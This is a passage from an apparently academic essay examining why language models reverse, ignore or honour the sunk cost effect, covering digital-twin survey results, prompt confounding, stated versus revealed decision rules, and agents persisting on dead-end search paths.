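Believing that people are rational would produce only a null effect, so the models must expect past spending to make people less likely to continue, which means λₚ is negative.

A model might produce the reversed effect by overcorrecting. It might start from the ordinary effect, then subtract too much on the assumption that a thoughtful person recognises the fallacy and resists it. If the card would normally add 4 cups from Coffee Connection and the model subtracts 5 for good judgement, the twin shows a reversal of 1 cup. Much of what people write about sunk costs advises against honouring them, so a model could come to overestimate how many people follow that advice.

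Researchers could test this assumption with existing data. If the models predict more resistance to sunk costs from better reasoners, the reversal should be largest among twins whose profiles contain high scores for cognitive reflection and financial literacy, and twins with low scores might even show the ordinary effect. The twins' answers don't correlate with those of their humans, but this does not settle the question, because the twins' answers could vary with their profiles in a way that real people's don't.

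A model could also believe that people who have already spent a lot become cautious. Howard and colleagues cite a 1997 article by Zeelenberg and van Dijk on a reverse sunk cost effect in risky decisions. Its title suggests that people sometimes have too much invested to gamble. The belief would therefore have some basis, but buying coffee involves little risk, and the real respondents to this question showed a large effect in the ordinary direction.

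### Where the twins misjudged coffee drinkers

Zhang and Ma's supplementary results include the averages underlying their reversals. As before, the table converts them to cups from Coffee Connection, the distant shop that sells the card.

| | With the card | Without the card | Sunk cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.36 | 5.12 | +4.24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 6.47 | 5.05 | +1.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 13.60 | 14.48 | −0.88 |
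| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 9.99 | 11.31 | −1.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.02 | 8.82 | −1.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.37 | 15.18 | −4.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 7.71 | 19.18 | −11.47 |

The accompanying t-values are not reported with a consistent sign convention, so the averages are a better guide to the direction of the effect. In those averages, the reversal ranges from less than 1 cup to more than 11.

The five reversing models were most wrong about people who had not bought a card and so had no sunk cost. Without the card, these models overestimated purchases from the distant shop by 3.7 to 14.1 cups. With the card, four of the five came within 2.4 cups of the human average, and Qwen was 4.2 cups too high.

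That mistake resembles the one in the gambling experiment, because the models expected people to pursue money more single-mindedly than they do. Such behavior would not really be more rational, though. Someone who drives ten minutes each way to save 50 cents on a single cup earns $1.50 an hour, before paying for fuel. A rational person who values their time even modestly would buy most of their coffee nearby, as the real respondents did.

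However, this error explains only why the twins bought so much from the distant shop without the card. The saving is 50 cents with or without the card, so a model that overestimates people's thrift should do so in both versions and show no sunk cost effect. Gemma's twins went from about 19 cups without the card to about 8 with it, so something about the card must have changed the model's predictions of what they would do.

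DeepSeek V4-Flash, the exception, fits the view quite well. Without the card, its average was within a tenth of a cup of the human one, and the card moved that average in the same direction as the human one, but only about a third as far. It was also the only one of the six models to reproduce omission bias and myside bias. In this survey, myside bias meant supporting a ban on a German car in America more than a ban on an American car in Germany. When the question about African countries mentioned a high number, V4-Flash's average answer was 45, and when it mentioned a low number, the average was 30, while three of the other models almost always gave the correct 54. V4-Flash seems to have been better at answering as someone who is biased and doesn't know the facts.

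But V4-Flash could barely predict which people would honour the sunk cost. Its answers to the coffee question had a correlation of 0.007 with those of the real respondents. If it succeeded because it modelled people more accurately, that accuracy applied to the average person and not to the individuals in the profiles. The explanation is also partly circular, because the evidence for the greater accuracy is that the model reproduced more human biases, including the sunk cost effect.

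Researchers could test this view independently by asking V4-Flash and the models that reversed to estimate how 100 ordinary people would answer each version of the coffee question, with no profile. Liu and colleagues included a similar task with gambles, in which the models estimated the percentage of people choosing each option. GPT-4o still leaned towards the payoff rule, but less strongly (0.85, down from 0.94). If DeepSeek V3.1 predicted the ordinary effect for a crowd while its twins reversed it, the model would have accurate information about how people decide but fail to use it when answering as one of them. If it predicted a reversal for the crowd as well, that would be the first direct support for the view.

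## The view that the wording of the item and prompt produces the reversal

The card version of the question changes more than the $50 payment. It also mentions a regular price of $3.00 and presents Java Coffee as a new shop and the reader as someone who buys discount cards. The explanations so far assume that the payment turns the twins away from Coffee Connection. But if any of these other details changes what a model assumes about the future, its twins could buy less from Coffee Connection while ignoring the $50. The model could then follow the economist's rule, for itself and for others, and still show a reversal.

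### Unintended confounding

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, explain how this can happen. People in an ordinary experiment already have incomes, habits and tastes, and random assignment makes these similar on average across the two groups, even if the researcher never measures them. A simulated respondent has only the features stated in the prompt. The model has to fill in the rest, and it may fill in different details when the prompt changes. Zhang and Ma call this unintended confounding and count it as a threat to digital twins in general. For instance, a prompt that gives a person's age as 65 may also lead the model to make assumptions about retirement, health and income.

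Let U stand for everything relevant that the prompt leaves out. The condition for a fair comparison, which Gui and Toubia call unconfoundedness, is that U has the same distribution in both versions:

P(U | card) = P(U | no card).

Now let f be the average number of cups from Coffee Connection, U₁ what the model assumes when it reads about the card and U₀ what it assumes otherwise. The measured difference has two parts:

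[f(card, U₁) − f(no card, U₁)] + [f(no card, U₁) − f(no card, U₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the card with the assumptions held fixed. The second is the effect of the changed assumptions, and it is zero when the condition holds. For a model that ignores sunk costs, the first bracket is zero, so the whole result comes from the second.

Gui and Toubia demonstrated the problem with prices. They varied the price of each of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice its normal level and had GPT-4o-mini fill in blanks about the shopping trip. As the stated price rose, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing brand, and more days until the product expired, although an experimenter who changed only the product's price would leave all three unchanged.

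Among about 1,000 Americans who answered a similar survey, demand fell steadily as prices rose, but the model's demand first rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded. If a high price leads the model to treat rival brands as expensive too, the simulated shopper has less reason to switch. This link is plausible, but the main analysis does not establish it because the blanks and the purchases came from separate prompts.

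According to Gui and Toubia, the underlying problem is that such a prompt can mean two different things. It can mean what a shopper would do if somebody set the price at this level, or what shoppers do when they come across this price in ordinary life, where prices move together. In causal notation, with D as the price and Y as the purchase, the first is P(Y | do(D)) and the second is P(Y | D). Most text about shopping describes ordinary life, so a model may well answer the second question when the researcher means the first.

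A detailed profile seems to help. The twins built by Toubia and colleagues answered the same pricing study, and their demand fell as prices rose, except when the product was free. But a model can't infer from someone's personality and income how often that person buys coffee, whether the ten-minute drive is on the way to work or what the terms of the discount card are.

### The coffee question line by line

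The table lists what a model might infer from the card version and how each inference would affect purchases from Coffee Connection. These are conjectures, since no study has tested what models infer from this question.

| Wording in the card version | Possible inference | Cups from Coffee Connection |
|---|---|---|
| The person paid $50 for a card | A regular customer who doesn't mind the drive | more |
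| The person paid $50 for a card | Less money left, so the cheaper cup matters more | more |
| The person paid $50 for a card | The card can be returned or resold | fewer |
| The regular price is $3.00 | $2.00 at Java Coffee is a bargain | fewer |
| Java Coffee has just opened | The new shop is worth trying or has opening offers | fewer |

The distances are the same in both versions, so the drive should matter only if the model imagines a different kind of person making it. Both versions also state that the respondent likes the two coffees equally, which should prevent inferences about taste, and both set the total at 20 cups.

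The first row is a serious problem for this view. People who buy a shop's discount card tend to go there often. If a model treated the card as evidence about its owner, as Gui and Toubia's analysis suggests it might, it would predict more loyalty and show the ordinary sunk cost effect. The most obvious form of confounding would therefore produce the opposite of the reversal, so the view holds only if one of the other inferences outweighs it.

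The word "just" may be the best explanation in the wording for the reversal. Both versions describe Java Coffee's price as "just $2.00". Without the card, the phrase is odd because Java Coffee charges more than its competitor. With the card, it follows a regular price of $3.00, so $2.00 sounds cheap. A model that compared those two prices would find the nearby shop a dollar cheaper per cup and have no reason to choose the drive. The prompt states that the card holder pays $1.50, which should prevent this mistake but may not always do so.

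An inference about the card's resale value could produce a reversal even if the reasoning that follows is correct. Respondents are never told that the $50 is non-refundable. Suppose a respondent would pay 20 cents to avoid each drive. Coffee Connection saves 50 cents a cup, for a net gain of 30 cents, so without the card the respondent buys all 20 cups there.

Suppose the model assumes the card could be sold for $15. Keeping it for the next 20 cups gains 20 × $0.30 = $6, and selling it gains $15, so a respondent who expects to need no more than those 20 cups should sell. Coffee Connection would then charge them $3.00 a cup, so they would buy all 20 cups from Java Coffee. If one twin in five reasoned this way, the average would fall by 4 cups. λ would be zero for these twins, because $15 of the $50 was never sunk and the other $35 played no part in the decision.

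### Reversed effects in people

People sometimes react against past spending too, and models could have learned this from them. The clearest evidence that people do this comes from Negrini and colleagues, who gave participants a two-stage investment task with real money. The first investment started a project, and participants then decided whether to pay more to finish it or end it. The researchers varied the size of the first investment and whether the participant was responsible for it. The more participants had invested, the less likely they were to continue.

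An earlier version of the work, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020), also reports that responsibility made no difference and that people with a stronger dislike of waste did not react more strongly to sunk costs. The same participants showed the ordinary effect in hypothetical scenarios, but even those who showed it strongly there reversed it when their own money was at stake.

Negrini and colleagues argue that risk aversion can explain the reversal if people consider the investment separately from the rest of their money. For example, suppose a participant starts with 20 tokens and values a total of w tokens at the square root of w. Finishing a project costs 4 tokens and has an even chance of returning 10, for an average gain of 1 token.

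| Tokens already spent | Tokens left | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.47 | 4.55 | continue |
| 16 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.58 | stop |

The sunk cost matters here because it leaves the participant with less, so the possible loss of the last 4 tokens matters more to them. Someone who also counted their savings at home would barely notice the difference. Negrini and colleagues think loss aversion could produce the same pattern, and the earlier version reports that participants already facing a loss invested less. Zeelenberg and van Dijk had already described a reversal in gambling choices in *A reverse sunk cost effect in risky decision making* (1997).

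It is hard to see how a twin would generalize from these results to the coffee question, which involves no stated risk and no real money. People show the ordinary effect on hypothetical questions, so a model that had learned when people reverse the effect should have shown the ordinary effect here.

Budgeting is a more promising precedent because it doesn't depend on risk. The psychologist Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set mental budgets for kinds of spending and track what they have used. Once they reach the limit, they may refuse to spend more even if doing so would bring in more than it costs. A respondent who thinks "I have already spent enough on coffee" would be reasoning this way, and the thought is common enough for models to have picked it up.

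A budget for all coffee, however, favours Coffee Connection. Suppose the respondent allows $80 for coffee and has spent $50 on the card. The remaining $30 pays for 20 cups at $1.50 but only 15 at $2.00, so a tight budget is a reason to use the card. The reversal appears only if the budget is for Coffee Connection alone. A respondent who allows $60 for that shop has $10 left after buying the card, enough for 6 cups, and gets the other 14 from Java Coffee. Without the card, the same $60 would cover all 20. A separate account for one of two coffee shops seems less natural than the separate accounts people may keep for housing and entertainment.

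A model could also be copying the language of budgeting without working out what it implies. Researchers could test this by saying in the prompt that an employer paid for the card. The price and the discount would stay the same, but the money would not come from the respondent's budget, so a reversal caused by budgeting should disappear.

### What the profile may add

The rest of the prompt could also contribute to the reversal. In a twin's prompt, the coffee question comes after the person's answers to questions on compound interest, inflation, probability and logic. These may make the model more likely to answer the coffee question as if it were another test item.

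Correct arithmetic would not cause a reversal, since 20 cups cost $30 at Coffee Connection, with or without the card, and $40 at Java Coffee. But a model could easily add the $50 already paid, get $80 for Coffee Connection and choose Java Coffee. Adding the $50 would be right for someone deciding whether to buy the card for only 20 cups, but for someone who already owns it, this amounts to a λ of −1, because the future saving would have to exceed everything spent so far. This mistake would fit the very large reversal in Gemma's twins, but the explanation remains a guess, since the twins only had to return a number and the published results include no reasoning.

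Gui and Toubia provide some indirect evidence on the content of profiles. They predicted purchases in the pricing study using data from the Twin-2K-500 panel, adding information about the respondents in twelve steps. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual probability of buying a product at a given price. Each row includes the information from all the rows above it.

| Added to the profile | Average error, percentage points |
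|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 22.5 |
| Tightwad-to-spendthrift score | 9.7 |
| Discount rate and present bias | 9.9 |
| Risk aversion | 14.1 |
| Loss aversion | 14.8 |
| Financial literacy | 15.2 |
| Numeracy | 17.1 |
| Nine further scores | 19.3 |

Adding one directly relevant fact about spending to the prompt more than halved the error, but most later additions increased it. Gui and Toubia suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, a tendency known as focalism. In another test, they added the price of a competing brand to a prompt about Coca-Cola. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and also care about things other than price.

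Focalism could explain why most of the twins without a card chose to save 50 cents a cup, since the price difference is one of the few facts in the question. With the card, a model might give too much weight to the $50 and the $3.00 and too little to the saving.

The steps offer only weak support for the idea that tests of reasoning cause the error. The financial literacy step added 0.4 points to the error and the numeracy step added 1.9, while the risk aversion step added 4.2. A note in the prompt described high present bias as a departure from normative economic behaviour, yet that step changed the error by only 0.2 points. The order of the steps was fixed, and each step might have added a different amount in another order. These profiles also contained summary scores, whereas the twins in the coffee experiment received people's answers to each question.

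Other results suggest that relevance is what matters. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to personality tests, profiles limited to the most relevant survey answers did almost as well as complete ones, and demographic facts alone did worse. A coffee twin given only a spending scale and a few facts about commuting might therefore do better than one given hundreds of answers, and this would be easy to test.

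Toubia and colleagues tried different prompt variants, but their published comparison gives only accuracy averaged over 17 tasks, so it does not show whether changing the prompt removes the reversal. If a variant had moved the twins' coffee answers closer to the human answers by 3.4 cups out of 20, accuracy on that task would have risen by 17 points, but the overall average would have risen by only 1.

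### Counting the wrong shop

Models' answers can depend on details of wording and format that shouldn't matter. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) asked models which variables were confounders in a well-known trial of heart drugs, for which experts had already published lists of confounders. The models' judgments varied with the wording of the prompt and even with the order of the multiple-choice options.

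The coffee question asks for a number, so it has no options to reorder. But it asks about Java Coffee, while most of the card version is about Coffee Connection. If a model gave the number of cups for the wrong shop, the mistake would be in the answers themselves, so scoring people and twins the same way, as Wang and colleagues did, would not reveal it.

The averages from Zhang and Ma give a reason to check whether the models counted cups from Coffee Connection instead of Java Coffee. DeepSeek V3.1 gave an average of 9.63 cups with the card and 4.82 without. The effect is reversed if these are purchases from Java Coffee, as the question intends, but the numbers are close to the human averages of 9.36 and 5.12 if they are purchases from Coffee Connection. For the five models that showed the reversed effect, the Coffee Connection reading reduces the average error without the card from 8.7 cups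 to 2.9 and leaves the error with the card at about 2 cups.

The match may be a coincidence. The question names Java Coffee plainly, and it would be surprising if five capable models got it wrong in most of their answers. The swap also makes gpt-oss-120b worse in both versions. A researcher could settle the matter by asking for the number of cups from each shop, or by having the model repeat the question before it answers. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini repeat the question, but published only its overall accuracy, 70.45%.

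### People read the same words

One objection is that more than 2,000 people read the same question and showed the ordinary effect. If the wording suggested that the card could be sold or that Java Coffee was a bargain, they should have read it that way too.

People have less to infer than a model does, though. A respondent knows how much coffee they drink, how they feel about driving and roughly what a discount card involves, and reading about a card doesn't change that. A model has to infer these things, so the same words can affect its answer more. This reply is stronger for inferences about the person, such as habits and budgets, than for inferences about the shops, which people also had to make from the text.

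Agreement among the models is less of a problem for this view, because models trained on overlapping text could easily make the same guesses. But the view then implies that DeepSeek V4-Flash made different guesses, and nobody has shown that it did.

However, the reply makes the view hard to refute. Some inferences favour Coffee Connection and others favour Java Coffee, so the view could explain a positive effect, a null effect or a reversal once the result is known. It needs evidence about the inferences that does not come from the reversal.

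Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank method could test this view. Researchers would give each model both versions and have it fill in how often the person buys coffee, how inconvenient the drive is and whether the card can be returned. If the answers were the same with and without the card, unintended confounding would be an unlikely cause of the reversal. If they differed, researchers could add the missing facts to both versions and see whether the reversal shrank. They would also need to watch for focalism, which extra facts can introduce.

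Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, which they call unblinding. In the pricing study, they told the model that the price was drawn at random and that each customer saw only one price. Errors fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model, and in GPT-4o-mini the average error dropped from 53.2 to 39.7 percentage points. But they also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may explain some of the improvement. In a sunk cost study, a model told about the two versions might also recognise the textbook experiment and give the textbook result.

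A free card avoids that risk. Ronayne and colleagues gave some of their participants a lottery ticket without making them work for it, and a third version of the coffee question could likewise state that Coffee Connection gave the card away. This would remove the $50 payment but keep the regular price, the discount and the new competitor. If the twins turned away from Coffee Connection as often as with the paid card, the payment could not be the cause. If they did so only when they had paid, the $3.00 price and the new shop could not explain the reversal. Both card versions should also say that the card cannot be returned or sold, because otherwise part of its price may not be sunk.

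## The view that models state one rule and act on another

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that uses tools to work on software, has spent forty steps on a repair without making progress. In separate conversations, the same model correctly explains why past effort should not count, and it recommends stopping when given a vignette about a failing project. Yet in the task itself, it keeps trying the same repair.

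Researchers can measure a model's explanation of the rule, its answer to a question, and its actions over a series of steps. According to this view, questionnaires capture only the explanation and the answer, while a tendency to persist appears in the actions. If this is right, the null effects in most vignettes are weak evidence of how models behave on longer tasks.

### How well a stated rule predicts choices

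Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han applied this distinction to decision rules in language models in *Alignment Revisited* (2025). They used general questions to find which of two principles a model favoured, such as risk neutrality or risk aversion in investing, and specific scenarios to measure how often its choices followed that principle. If a model endorses risk neutrality in 90% of the general questions but follows it in 40% of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.5. Across six sets of questions about risk, the average deviation was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

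However, part of the measured gap between stated preferences and choices depends on how researchers ask. The study's general questions and scenarios did not always concern the same decision maker. For example, one general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the matching scenario has the model choose a partner as a man named Peter. A model can answer these differently without contradicting itself. The permitted answers also matter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated preferences matched choices better when models could answer the general questions neutrally, because this removed weak preferences. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

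In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by giving the models rules they already knew. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented characters. One character, for instance, chose between apartments using fixed, randomly drawn weights for features such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights each model was using from its new choices, and separately asked it to report them. The two sets of weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After further training on accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75, even for characters left out of this training. Models can therefore report their own rules with some accuracy, but a model could still say that past spending has no weight in its decisions when it has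 a little.

The same method would work for sunk costs. If a model's choices are somewhat random, its probability of continuing could be

1 / (1 + e^(−β(E + λS))),

where β is decisiveness, as before. A researcher would vary the expected payoff E and the sum already spent S independently, and fit the formula to the model's choices. The coefficient on E estimates β and the coefficient on S estimates βλ, so dividing the second by the first gives the revealed λ. With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.05, for example, λ is 0.1. In a fresh conversation, the researcher would then ask how much expected loss the model would accept for each dollar already spent. If it said none, its stated λ would be zero and the gap would be 0.1. A negative revealed λ would show up just as clearly.

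Some questionnaires do predict how models behave. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured attitudes to risk in 54 models and kept the 29 that answered coherently enough. Models that described themselves in surveys as more willing to take risks also gave riskier advice on 508 real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The models' choices between lotteries did not predict their advice or correlate with their survey answers. When the stakes were small, many models treated the lotteries as maths problems and chose the option with the highest expected value. The models' choices differed only when the stakes were at least $1,000.

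A sunk cost vignette also has a textbook answer, so it may hide differences between models in the same way. A survey question about how hard it is to drop an unfinished project might predict behaviour better. But the dilemmas called for a single piece of advice, so the experiment doesn't show that surveys predict persistence over many steps. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found that the link between self-reports and behaviour was weak and depended on the questionnaire. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the link disappeared when the self-report and the behaviour came from separate sessions. A model that has just explained the economist's rule may therefore follow it in that conversation but not in the next.

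A model can also act against its own correct statements within a single task. In one experiment in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It first calculated a score for each option that combined the average payoff so far with a bonus for options it had rarely tried. It identified the right option this way 89% of the time but did not reliably choose it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which gpt-oss-20b, moving through a grid, correctly reported a wall in one direction and then chose that direction. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

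### Jev's refusals and the probabilities behind them

The clearest sunk cost result of this kind comes from Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI for use inside other software. Jev selects an answer from a list and gives a probability for every option, but returns no text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev Arkes and Blumer's investment question and an edited version, each with and without a prior investment and with the answers in both orders. They collected 250 responses for each of the eight combinations.

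All 2,000 responses refused to invest. By the usual measure, the sunk cost effect was exactly zero. The average probability assigned to investing nevertheless rose when money had already gone into the project:

| Version | First answer listed | No prior investment | Prior investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.00% | 7.12% |
| Original | Yes | 1.00% | 5.92% |
| Edited | No | 0.00% | 9.16% |
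| Edited | Yes | 0.00% | 9.39% |

These increases are far too large to be random variation between responses. Jev's answer stayed the same because Jev always selects the most probable option, and the probability of investing never came close to 50%. The increases could still change what software does. For example, a company might have a manager review any project for which Jev's probability of investing is above 5%. In both versions, the manager would then see the project only if the company had already spent money on it.

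Similar effects could be hidden in some of the null results for chatbots. Chen and colleagues collected 30 responses per version. If a model said yes with a probability of 7.12%, about two of those responses would be yes, and there would be an 11% chance of seeing none, so they could have missed an effect of this size. Bose's samples were larger, and zero acceptances in 160 trials put the likely upper limit on the acceptance rate at about 2.3%. But that limit applies to the sampled answers, and Bose used a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely answers rarer than the model's underlying probabilities imply.

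Jev produces no text, so it cannot state a rule, and it made a single decision each time. Its results therefore show a gap between an answer and the probabilities behind it, not one between a stated rule and behaviour over time. They also could not have shown a reversal, because the probability of investing was already 1% or zero before any spending. Part of the rise in the original version may be due to the different bargains offered in Arkes and Blumer's two conditions.

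Another of the study's experiments shows the risk of generalizing from two scenarios. Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34.31 points in the original framing problem, but lowered it by 10.67 points in an edited one. Jev chose the safe option almost every time in both problems. The sunk cost effect, by contrast, had the same direction in both of its scenarios. Imperatrice and colleagues also cite a 2026 article by Zhen-Song Chen and co-authors in which the direction of sunk cost effects varied between models and conditions.

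### Search agents on a dead-end path

Xiao and Yu studied models over a series of steps. For their sunk cost experiment, they built 200 small collections of invented documents, each with a question that an agent could answer by searching. In one, the question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The right path leads through the curator's delegation to her name, Dagny Hollman, and then to the laboratory she founded. A wrong path leads through the organizing committee to a different person and organization.

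Before an agent began, the researchers filled its conversation with up to ten searches along the wrong path and the results those searches would really have returned. The record looked like the agent's own work. The researchers then told the agent to continue from where it had left off and answer the question. It could still make 12 searches or document openings of its own, however long the record was.

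A long history might distract an agent whatever it contains, so the researchers made a neutral history with the same number of steps and results per search, and almost the same length, but with documents unrelated to either path. They counted a switch when at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the right path. The table shows how much less often agents switched after ten dead-end steps than after ten neutral ones.

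| Model | Fall in switching, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 55.3 to 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 12.4 to 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 10.3 to 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 4.4 to 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 4.0 to 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 to 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 2.1 to 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | −1.9 to 1.9 |

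The drop was significant in every model except MiniMax. Qwen3-Next switched in all trials without a history, in 87% after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead-end history. Most of its failure to switch therefore came from the history's content rather than its length. The other models still found the right path in more than 80% of trials.

This experiment could hardly have detected a reversal either. Every model except Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of trials after the neutral history, so a dead end could not have made those models switch more often.

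The instruction to continue from where the agent had left off may also have contributed. After ten searches about the organizing committee, an agent trying to follow instructions could read this as a request to run another one.

Xiao and Yu also tested whether it mattered who had done the work. They summarized the record in writing and presented it as either the agent's own work so far or notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model, and for eight of the ten they could rule out a difference larger than five points. If anything, Qwen3-Next switched less when the work was described as someone else's. Personal responsibility, which Staw thought drove escalation in people, therefore does not seem to explain why these agents persisted. They may still have given weight to past effort regardless of whose it was.

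In an exploratory version, the agents did the unproductive work themselves. The researchers arranged the results of the first five searches to favour the dead end, then let the search tool work normally. Many agents answered before they reached a normal search. Among the trials that reached one, agents switched in 24 of 25 with Qwen3-Next, 85% of 199 with Opus 5 and about half of 76 with Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-Next's strong persistence may therefore depend on the ready-made record. But this version had fewer dead-end steps and no neutral comparison, and the few Qwen3-Next trials that reached a normal search may not have been typical.

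### Fishing nets and the cost of giving up

A game with explicit gains and losses measures persistence more directly. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a game that earlier researchers had designed to study why people stay with a goal too long. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish and scores a point for each full net. Each round offers a certain amount of each animal. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches to another loses everything in the net. The amounts offered change gradually from round to round and sometimes jump.

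Suppose a net holds 33 units and already contains 20 crab. Crab offers have fallen to 1 a round, while fish offers are at 6. If offers stay at these levels, finishing the crab takes 13 more rounds, while throwing the crab away and filling the net with fish takes 6. A player who follows the economist's rule gives up the crab. The 20 crab matter to the decision only because they reduce the amount still to collect.

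The researchers calculated the value of giving up at each point, using a model that searches possible future rounds. They estimated each player's indifference point, the value at which the player is equally likely to give up or continue. An ideal player has an indifference point of zero. A positive one means holding on too long, and a negative one means quitting too soon. The indifference point corresponds to λS in the formal model of sunk costs. Each language model played 40 games of 300 rounds.

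| Player | Average indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 |
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did not differ significantly from people in persistence, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted so much that the researchers could not calculate an indifference point. It abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 games, once in each.

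A model can score like people for different reasons. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people and was worse at picking the best alternative when it switched, so Molinaro and colleagues attribute its apparent similarity to people to generally poor play. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, but the human data were public and its training data may have included them.

Centaur, which was trained on human choices, is the only model here that tended toward the reversed effect. This is weak evidence of a reaction against past investment, because Centaur often failed to name an available option and its choices were erratic. A player that picked animals at random would abandon its net two times in three, so it would also seem to quit too soon.

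### Persistence as copying

Persistence might have nothing to do with past costs. A language model predicts text that fits what came before, so after a record full of crab, it is likely to choose crab again. In Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, players chose which of six potions to brew on each trial and forfeited nothing by switching. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B still repeated their choice more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about as often as people, and Centaur less often. Except for Qwen3 32B, the models differed from people in the same direction as in the fishing game. A general tendency to repeat choices could therefore explain much of the fishing result.

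In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs of copying in models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Each word of a new response drew heavily on words at about the same position in the agent's earlier responses, as one would expect if the model were using those responses as templates. Erasing most of the history at intervals raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight kinds of task from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1. However, erasing the history also removes the record of past effort, so an agent that honoured sunk costs might improve too.

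A control has to keep the earlier action in the record and change what the record implies about it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, did this with six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a command that was going to fail, followed by an error message, a report of success or a neutral acknowledgement. Let P be the probability that the model writes the same command next. The change in log P after a failure has two parts:

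[log P(neutral record) − log P(no record)] + [log P(failure record) − log P(neutral record)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the command in the text, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The total was positive in all six models, whereas it would be negative in a model that learned from its mistakes. Among four candidate commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Having the command in the text accounted for 83% of the increase. An instruction not to repeat the command made no difference, but replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

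These models are far smaller than the search agents, and Gumaan found that the copying effect weakened as models grew. Repeating a command word for word is also cruder than staying with a line of enquiry. Still, the experiment shows that persistence after failure can arise almost entirely from the wording of the record.

Xiao and Yu's neutral history rules out length as the main cause, and their change of author makes personal responsibility unlikely. Neither control rules out copying, because the dead-end history contains names and search terms that lead further down the wrong path, while the neutral history does not. Copying would also explain why changing the author made no difference, since the previous assistant's work contains the same words as the agent's own.

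Varying the cost without changing the steps would separate the two explanations. One version of a prompt could state that each of the ten dead-end searches had cost one cent, and another that each had cost $100, with further searches free in both. If agents persisted equally in both versions, copying would be the better explanation. If they persisted more at $100, this would be a sunk cost effect, and if they persisted less, a reversed one. Varying the number of steps instead would not separate the explanations, because more steps also give the agent more text to copy.

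The fishing game allows another check when a player has just filled a net. The next net is empty, so switching to a better offer forfeits nothing. If a model still stays with crab, it is repeating its earlier choice. A model that switches readily with an empty net but tends to stay with a half-full one is avoiding the loss of what it has collected.

### Why the gap does not explain the reversal

Even if models honour sunk costs when they act, this would not explain why digital twins reverse the effect in a survey. A model that applies the economist's rule to a questionnaire shows no effect there, however it acts later. Explaining the reversal requires an assumption from another view, for instance that the models learned "stop" instead of the economist's rule. The gap between words and actions would then explain only why the same model might persist in a longer task.

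Jev's probabilities suggest a possible defence of this view, since a model can lean towards continuing without its answer showing it. But Zhang and Ma generally left the temperature at the providers' default settings, so their twins' answers should partly reflect the less probable options. If the twins had a hidden leaning towards Coffee Connection when they held the card, some of it should have appeared in averages over about a thousand answers per condition. In five of the six models, those averages moved away from Coffee Connection.

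The evidence for the gap also comes from different models. None of the search agents or fishing players was among the seven models that answered the coffee question as twins. Barkett and colleagues reported escalation when copies of o4-mini discussed an investment, but o4-mini was in neither group. Differences between models could therefore explain some of the contrast between the reversed answers and the persistent actions.

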